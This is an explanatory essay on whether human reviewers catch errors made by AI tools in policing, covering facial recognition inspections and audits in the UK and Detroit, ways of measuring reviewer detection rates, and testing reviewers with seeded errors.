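All these laws are based on the assumption that a human reviewer makes an AI tool safer. The American scholar Ben Green argues in a 2021 paper on the flaws of human oversight policies that this assumption can do harm. People are not good at catching a machine's errors, so requiring them to oversee a bad tool makes it look safe enough to buy without fixing it. When the tool fails, the blame can fall on the reviewer, who probably had no say in buying it.

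British police forces defended the lower threshold for face searches by promising that a human would make the decision, but the lower threshold sent reviewers more false matches. Vendors of police AI leave the checking to officers while also selling the software as a way to save officers time. It saves time only if checking the text takes less time than writing it, and the vendor bears none of the burden if it doesn't.

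Green's critics answer that he describes badly designed oversight, and that enforceable conditions can make a review meaningful. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams is probably the best example of such conditions in this field. It bars police from going straight from a face match to a lineup, and it doesn't rely on any officer being alert to automation bias. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner said in his response to the UK consultation that self-regulation and voluntary standards can't be relied on to safeguard human rights. He later called for powers of audit, inspection and compliance.

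It is hard to tell whether an organisation has met the conditions. Langer and colleagues expect many organisations to use checklists, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether somebody has told the reviewer about overtrust. They worry that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, and that after a failure an organisation could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option. Bauer similarly argues that under the AI Act a regulator can see that a company assigned and trained somebody, but that this is poor evidence that the person can overturn an output in practice.

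Bauer proposes that the provider of the oversight promise to pay if its work fails. The promised payment has to exceed the loss, because the client won't always be able to prove the failure. If v is the loss and θ the chance of proving the failure, the payment must be at least v/θ to cover the client's loss on average. Suppose a firm reviews the contracts tool's output, and a failed review would cost the company £100,000. With a 50 per cent chance of proof, the firm must promise £200,000. If the firm checks the output with software built on the same underlying model, the software and the tool may make the same mistakes, which makes failure harder to prove. If the chance of proof falls to 40 per cent, the firm must promise £250,000.

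The firm may not have £250,000, and a court may refuse to enforce a payment so far above the loss. Bauer knows of no court that has yet recognised maintaining human oversight as an interest that would justify such a payment. He also runs a compliance business, and his paper can't show whether such promises improve reviews because it is a theoretical model. Money would also do little for someone in prison. But if a vendor refuses to promise anything, the buyer learns something about its confidence in the product.

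Green's argument is stronger for tools that don't work, because review can't make a useless prediction useful. His critics have a stronger case for tools like face search, which finds both real culprits and innocent lookalikes, because a reviewer with other evidence can often tell them apart. An agency should have to show that its reviewers have the evidence, time and authority they need before it may cite them as a safeguard. An agency that can't provide these shouldn't use the tool.

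Each party should then be responsible for what it controlled. If the reviewer in the contracts case had the thread about the safety certificate and didn't read it, the mistake is hers. If her manager gave her one morning for 4,000 messages, he should answer for what she missed. The company should answer for the mailbox that nobody loaded, and the vendor for printing "high confidence" without a test to support it. With one record for each claim, an investigator could work out afterwards which of these had happened, but without those records the file would name only the reviewer.

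### A workshop on thirteen police uses

Green's own remedy would require an agency to justify using a tool at all, with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted it. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) tried something a little like this in the UK. They brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day to judge 13 uses of AI in policing, with particular attention to racial bias. Mixed groups rated each use as low risk, medium risk (acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or unacceptable.

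The table shows the six uses closest to the work of investigators. Not every group rated every use.

| Use of AI | Ratings by group | Main condition or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying, analysing or summarising incident reports | 1 low, 2 medium | AI should assist, and somebody must be accountable for the text |
| Transcribing or translating calls, statements and interviews | 1 low, 3 medium, 1 unacceptable | A human must verify the output. Cultural misunderstandings could hurt Black victims and witnesses |
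| Live facial recognition | 3 medium | Only for high-harm crime, with checks on who is on the watchlist |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 3 medium, 2 unacceptable | Never as the only tool |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 2 medium, 3 unacceptable | Bias, over-reliance and the effect on victims |
| Predicting who will reoffend | 4 unacceptable | The data are biased, and a prediction may not prevent anything |

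Jorgensen and colleagues count three of the 13 uses as rejected outright, which is hard to reconcile with the ratings. Only the prediction of reoffending was unacceptable to every group that rated it. Seven of the others, including recruitment, crime maps and a chatbot for the public, were never rated unacceptable.

Participants had doubts about human review. They worried that people propose a "human in the loop" for recruitment without explaining how it would work. One concern about body camera footage was that supervisors might lack the resources to review it properly and would come to rely on the AI. A worksheet on transcripts included the question "how much time is being saved if everything is being checked over?" Participants also wondered whether a force could hold officers responsible for AI-written reports without losing the time that the software was supposed to save. Checking every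 sentence may use up much of that time, but officers who don't do so are signing text they neither wrote nor fully checked.

We can't infer from the workshop what the British public thinks. The organisers recruited mostly through the network of a police programme on racial disparities, so many participants already cared about the subject. Every group considered the uses in the same order, which may have affected the later ratings. Nobody recorded the discussions, and the participants had no power to stop any of the uses.

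Courts have that power but use it sparingly. In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's revised policy on live facial recognition, finding that the policy constrained officers enough to satisfy European human rights law. The groups in the workshop had asked for more, including openness about who is on the watchlist, where the cameras are placed and how biased the results are. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a force had met such conditions. The UK government has a public register of algorithmic tools used by public bodies, but police forces don't have to contribute, and as of 2025 it contained two entries from them.

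## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer's rejection rate is the easiest thing to measure, because an agency can take it from its logs. A reviewer who rejects 6 per cent of the conclusions she sees is clearly not approving everything, but she may be rejecting correct conclusions while approving mistaken ones.

Suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 conclusions, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers, Hall and Price, each check all of them. Each rejects 60, but Hall catches 20 of the wrong conclusions and Price catches 45.

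| Measure | How to calculate it | Hall | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Rejected / all conclusions | 60 / 1,000 = 6% | 60 / 1,000 = 6% |
| Detection rate | Wrong conclusions rejected / all wrong conclusions | 20 / 50 = 40% | 45 / 50 = 90% |
| False rejection rate | Right conclusions rejected / all right conclusions | 40 / 950 = 4.2% | 15 / 950 = 1.6% |
| Remaining error rate | Wrong conclusions accepted / all accepted | 30 / 940 = 3.2% | 5 / 940 = 0.5% |

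A reviewer who rejected 60 conclusions at random would also have a rejection rate of 6 per cent. On average, she would catch three errors, and 5 per cent of the conclusions she accepted would be wrong, the same share as with no review.

A reviewer can reach a detection rate of 100 per cent by rejecting everything, so the detection rate needs to be reported with the false rejection rate. The remaining error rate is the measure that matters most to people accused in the accepted conclusions, but it depends on the tool as well as the reviewer. If a bad software update made 200 of the 1,000 conclusions wrong, Price would leave 2.5 per cent wrong instead of 0.5, despite being just as careful. To compare reviewers fairly, an agency has to give them the same batch of conclusions or random shares of it.

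Reviewers are harder to score when they can do more than accept or reject a claim. A correction should count as catching an error only if the new wording is right. Claims that a reviewer returns for more data need a separate count, because otherwise she could return every hard claim and appear to make no mistakes.

### Whether the review improves on the tool

Without review, the company would treat 950 of the 1,000 conclusions correctly. After Hall's review it treats 930 correctly, because she catches 20 errors but rejects 40 correct conclusions. After Price's review it treats 980 correctly. The gain from review is the number of errors caught minus the number of correct conclusions rejected, so Hall's review makes the results worse.

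That count gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. In the invented burglary, a wrongful arrest counted 20 times as much as a missed culprit. With the same weights, the weighted total of mistakes is 50 × 20 = 1,000 for accepting everything, 30 × 20 + 40 = 640 for Hall's review, and 5 × 20 + 15 = 115 for Price's. Hall's review is then better than accepting everything, though an agency that could afford to train her should probably do that first.

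A full test also measures the person without the tool. Evaluators randomly assign cases with known answers to the AI alone, the reviewer alone, or both together. Leaving out one of these three conditions can hide a failure. Suppose officers alone are right 80 per cent of the time, the tool alone 95 per cent, and officers with the tool 93 per cent. A vendor could truthfully advertise a 13-point improvement for officers, even though their review lowers the tool's accuracy by 2 points. A tool can also make a careful investigator less accurate than she was without it.

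Whether a reviewer and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone depends largely on what the reviewer can add. Someone using a good portrait to choose among the police software's candidates can add very little, while the West Fargo investigator could add information about where the picture came from. Expertise doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since wrong suggestions made even trained radiologists less accurate.

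### Planting errors

In real work, nobody has a list of all the wrong conclusions. An organisation can still test its reviewers with seeded errors, which are conclusions it knows are wrong and places among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them.

In the contracts case, one planted error could replace the correct statement that A asked the supplier to lower its price with the false statement that A told the supplier a rival's price, leaving the citation unchanged. Another could cite a message that doesn't exist, and a third could omit the buyer's reply about the safety certificate from a summary. The mix of errors matters a lot, because a test made up of fake citations would overstate the ability of a reviewer who checks links but never looks for omissions. The test also needs some conclusions known to be right, so that a reviewer can't score well by rejecting everything.

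If reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, their detection rate is 80 per cent, but with so few errors the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 92 per cent. If they caught 240 of 300, the interval would narrow to about 75 to 84 per cent.

The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose the same reviewers reject 40 real conclusions that prove to be wrong. If they catch real errors as often as seeded ones, the batch contained about 40 / 0.8 = 50 real errors, and they missed about ten. Given the interval, they could have missed anywhere from about 3 to 25. Both the estimate and the range assume that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. This is difficult to arrange, because whoever writes the seeds can only imitate errors that somebody has already noticed.

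A test with thirty seeded errors provides some information about a team's detection rate but very little about each member's. If five reviewers get six errors each, the plausible detection rate is 54 to 100 per cent for a reviewer who catches all six and 12 to 88 per cent for one who catches three. A manager who disciplined the second reviewer over those results might be punishing them for bad luck.

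### Airports and forensic laboratories

Airport security has used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, a knife or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener raises the alarm, a message tells her it was a test. If she lets the bag through, a message shows her what she missed. The airport records the result in both cases.

Forensic laboratories have long given examiners proficiency tests, but an examiner who knows she is being tested may work more carefully than usual. In a blind test, the laboratory's quality staff prepare a mock case with realistic packaging and paperwork and submit it as if it came from the police. The Houston Forensic Science Center mixes such cases into its examiners' ordinary work. Convincing mock cases take effort to prepare, because an experienced examiner may notice small details, such as handwriting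 on the evidence bag that is too neat.

Investigators can copy this method, but it carries more risk in their work. The picture of the gun disappears within seconds, and no passenger gets blamed for it. A seeded claim that A leaked a rival's price implicates a real man, and somebody may soon paste it into a briefing. The company should therefore begin with closed cases. If it wants to test live work, it can invent the people as well as the errors, block the software from exporting seeded items, and have somebody outside the review team keep a list of the seeds and remove them all before the file moves on. It shouldn't seed urgent cases, because a kidnap victim could die while investigators spend half an hour on a false lead.

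Another reason for a police force to keep the list is that the defence may fairly ask whether a false statement in a case file was originally inserted as a test, and the force needs to be able to answer.

Reviewers should know that errors are seeded, but not when. Secret testing might give slightly more natural results for a month or two, but somebody would find out, and reviewers who think their employer is trying to trick them may start rejecting good conclusions to be safe.

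Seeding also changes the work it measures. Adding thirty false alerts to the Metropolitan Police's live alerts in 2024–25 would have raised the share that were false from about 0.5 to 1.9 per cent. People searching images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, so officers would probably catch a larger share of false alerts during the test than in an ordinary week. Spreading the seeded alerts over a year would reduce this problem, but the results would take a year to collect.

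### Checking without planted errors

Blind re-review tests reviewers without putting anything false into a file. A colleague re-reviews a random mixture of accepted and rejected conclusions without seeing the original decisions. About six of 200 conclusions that Hall accepted would be wrong, compared with one of 200 that Price accepted. But a colleague no more attentive than Hall would find only two or three of the six, making Hall look better than she is. The colleague therefore needs more than Hall had: more time, the original items, and permission to ring the supplier. A high rate of agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence that they catch errors, because two reviewers who approve everything also agree every time.

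An agency can also wait to see how its cases turn out. A timesheet may show that the suspect was at work, or the real culprit may confess. But outcomes mostly come to light for conclusions that somebody acted on. If a reviewer rejects a correct lead, the agency is unlikely to find out. A guilty plea can also make a wrong conclusion look right.

A lack of reported bad outcomes may only mean that nobody counted them. Wilding and Boffey found in police chiefs' documents that, as of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database. Nobody knew how many people the police had questioned after a false match, and officers arrested Alvi Choudhury about two months later. Successes are also poorly documented. The Home Office says that facial recognition catches thousands of dangerous criminals a year, but Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police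 facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that the government has acknowledged it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition.

American records have similar gaps. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* describes a press investigation that found 17 police departments' records too sparse to show whether officers had tried to corroborate AI matches. Of the 23 departments with detailed records, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them with the crime. Detailed records make such arrests easier to discover, which gives departments a reason to record less.

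### Why regulators may settle for checklists

Langer and colleagues expect tests of compliance with the EU AI Act's oversight rules to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. In an experiment, a system's overseers would use it for a set time while evaluators recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the outputs they should have. Evaluators could also compare designs with, for instance, different on-screen explanations to see which helped overseers most.

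They see several obstacles to testing every system this way. Someone trained in psychology or human-computer interaction has to plan the study and interpret the results. A result from credit scoring may not apply to policing, or even to another office. It is unclear whether the agency should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. For some errors, there is also no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once.

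Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment only when a checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would miss an organisation that clearly passes the checklist but whose reviewers catch no errors. Hall, for example, may have completed her training, signed the notice about automation bias and had a working stop button all year without catching an error.

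A modest test also needn't take long. At 15 minutes a claim, reviewing 30 seeded errors takes seven and a half hours, and writing them might take another few days. The confidence interval would be too wide for an agency to claim that its reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, but if they caught six of the 30, it would know it had a serious problem. A rough experiment is probably more useful than a long checklist for finding out whether a review works at all.

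### The 2026 inspection of police face searches

In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which had examined the West Midlands football report, published an inspection of retrospective facial recognition. Police use that term for searching photographs on file. The Home Secretary had asked for the inspection a year earlier. It did not cover live cameras or the phone apps officers use to check faces in the street.

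Inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces in March and April 2026: the Metropolitan Police, British Transport Police, Cheshire, Dorset, Gwent, Northumbria and Surrey. British law enforcement now makes more than 300,000 search requests a year, according to Biometric Update. Two forces made over 25,000 requests in the year to March 2026, while several made fewer than a thousand.

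In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS inspectors describe the technique as valuable and proportionate when officers use it properly. It identifies suspects, missing people and the dead within seconds, without officers having to compare photographs by hand. It also spares some people from having their picture circulated in a media appeal, a privacy benefit that critics of the technology seldom mention.

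But the forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance, and many lacked the data to find out. Cheshire, one of the forces inspected, runs searches from within its crime management system to identify thieves. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) lists the stage of practice as "Untested".

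The inspectors found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. Experienced investigators generally knew they had to, while newer ones, who are more likely to request a search, often had a weaker grasp of the technology's limits. LBC reports that in a small number of cases, officers relied on the technology so heavily that it "led to inappropriate investigative action". Because so many forces keep poor records, it is hard to tell how small that number is.

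A separate Home Office survey, published at the same time, covered 779 users of the Police National Database. Nearly two-thirds could not remember any training on facial recognition in the previous year. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the users were wrong or unsure about this.

Those 779 people were only 13 per cent of the eligible users, and the others may know more or less than they do. They also had access to the database, and most of the existing guidance and training is intended for people with access. An investigator who only receives a name from one of them could easily know less. The survey also tested knowledge of a rule, and someone who answers correctly may still arrest a man based on his photograph when it is late and the picture looks convincing.

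Forces are supposed to audit 1 per cent of their search records. Figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council show what the 43 forces in England and Wales did:

| Result | Number of forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

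Only 12 of the 43 forces met the requirement, including the ten that did extra work. Like a reviewer who can't open the messages, an auditor without access to the database can't check the underlying records.

The requirement is also too low for small forces. A force that makes 1,000 searches a year has to audit only ten. If the auditor finds nothing wrong in those ten, the force can be 95 per cent confident only that the problem affects fewer than about 26 per cent of its searches. A force that makes 25,000 searches has to audit 250, and if the auditor finds nothing wrong in those, the limit falls to 1.2 per cent. A minimum number of files for every force would work better than a flat percentage. Even then, the audit will measure the quality of the review only if the auditor looks at the pictures again and asks what else connected the person with the crime.

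The inspection could not establish with certainty whether the bias in the database's algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests, so it did not rule this out. To find out, inspectors would need the searches that led to arrests, the other candidates in each search, and the later evidence about who committed the crime. Forces often did not have enough information to judge how well they used the technology, let alone trace its mistakes.

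Big Brother Watch concludes from the inspection that police are not logging their searches and that people could become suspects without any record of why. It is right about the danger, but the records seem to be "inconsistent" rather than absent. The group also objects that officers treat a "probability score" as proof. The score actually measures similarity, so even calling it a probability overstates what it shows.

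The inspectors made 16 recommendations. Every force should have a policy by the middle of 2027, and the audit requirements should be reviewed by then too. By the end of 2027 the police chiefs should set out what data forces must collect on the use and results of searches. This recommendation could help most in showing whether reviewers catch errors, but only if the data include the candidates officers rejected, their reasons, and what later enquiries found. A count of searches and arrests would give each force at most a rejection rate. The inspectors found a promising tool in West Yorkshire, where the FaceReveal software manages and analyses the force's searches.

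### What the data protection audits tested

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, published its overall findings in August 2026, after five audits of police forces: a joint one of South Wales and Gwent, and one each of Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. An audit of the Metropolitan Police was still to come.

The ICO made 107 recommendations, of which the forces accepted 93 fully and 14 in part. The title of Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* is more positive than the ICO's own account, *Facial recognition in policing*. The ICO found that forces generally had a documented legal basis and ways to report data breaches, but that compliance was inconsistent and needed "significant improvements". Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*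 lists the areas that needed work, including training, records of where images come from, and checks on accuracy and bias.

Greater Manchester got a "limited" rating for its retrospective searches because it had no policy for using the national database and had not defined who did what. West Yorkshire got "reasonable". Auditors based these ratings on policies, staff interviews, records and demonstrations. From these they can find out that nobody is responsible for checking a match, but not how many false matches a responsible person would let through, so West Yorkshire's better rating doesn't establish that its officers are better at rejecting lookalikes.

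The Essex force's own impact assessment reported one false match in 383,000 live scans. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms that the force had nevertheless paused its live cameras before the audit because of possible problems with accuracy and bias. The false-match figure does not measure how many wanted people the system missed, or whether it identified some groups more often than others.

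### Detroit's nine searches

Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Much of the fall came after the 2024 settlement with Robert Williams imposed stricter rules. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead. Victoria Camille, a member of the city's police oversight board, told BridgeDetroit that it was "a good thing" if officers hardly used the technology.

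She is right that fewer searches expose fewer people to a false match. Suppose, for illustration, that one search in ten produces a false lead and that reviewers catch 40 per cent of those. On average, a hundred searches would let six false leads through, and nine searches would let through about 0.5. That is a 91 per cent reduction with no change in the share of false leads that reviewers catch.

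To learn whether its reviewers have improved, Detroit would need to know how many candidates the nine searches returned, how many were wrong, and how many of the wrong ones officers rejected. One lead from nine searches could mean that reviewers have become strict, but it could equally mean that the pictures were poor or that the culprits weren't on file. With so few searches, the plausible rate of leads runs from under 1 per cent to 48 per cent, a range compatible with almost any change in practice.

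The settlement can't explain the whole fall either, since use had already dropped by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023. The lawsuits may have made detectives wary before the new rules did. Biometric Update reports that Detroit has spent nothing on the technology since 2022 and can use the Michigan State Police's system. Detroit's count could miss any searches that detectives informally asked another agency to run.

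Some of the searches that officers no longer run would have found a robber or a murderer, and the count doesn't include those missed matches. Detroit limits searches to violent crimes and home invasions, where missing a match matters most. British forces also search for less serious crimes. The inspectorate had earlier encouraged them to search more, and Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* mentions searches for crimes as minor as mail theft. A false match in a mail theft case can still bring officers to somebody's door, and the search has much less benefit to justify that risk.

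All nine of Detroit's searches in 2025 were for Black men. Its earlier false matches had led police to arrest three people, two of them Black men. The third, Porcha Woodruff, was a Black woman who was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours in 2023. The new rules have made another such arrest less likely, but nobody in Detroit has yet measured whether officers would recognise a false match sooner now than they did then.
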